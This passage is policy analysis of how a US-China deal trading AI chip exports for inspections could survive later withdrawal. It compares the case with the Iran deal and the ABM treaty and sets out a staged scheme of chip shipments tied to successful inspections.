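A later US president could abandon the agreement, as Trump abandoned the Iran deal. Senate ratification would help but would not prevent a withdrawal. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved, by giving six months' notice. China has no competitive elections, but it also has no independent court or legislature that could hold Xi or his successor to a promise.

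Congress could also pass a binding ban on chip exports to China, which would make American restrictions more predictable but stop a president from offering chips in return for inspections. Several bills would tighten chip controls, and McGuire and Harrell discussed laws that would force the Commerce Department to refuse licences. Sinocism expects Democrats to take a harder line on China after the Huang affair, but says Trump might ignore new chip laws as he ignored the TikTok law.

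The two governments could limit the damage from a broken deal by exchanging benefits in stages, whereas Iran made its largest concessions early. Suppose the United States licensed 10,000 chips to a supervised Chinese data centre every three months, and each shipment followed a successful inspection. If a new president stopped the shipments after a year, China would still have 40,000 chips, and the United States would have a year of inspection records.
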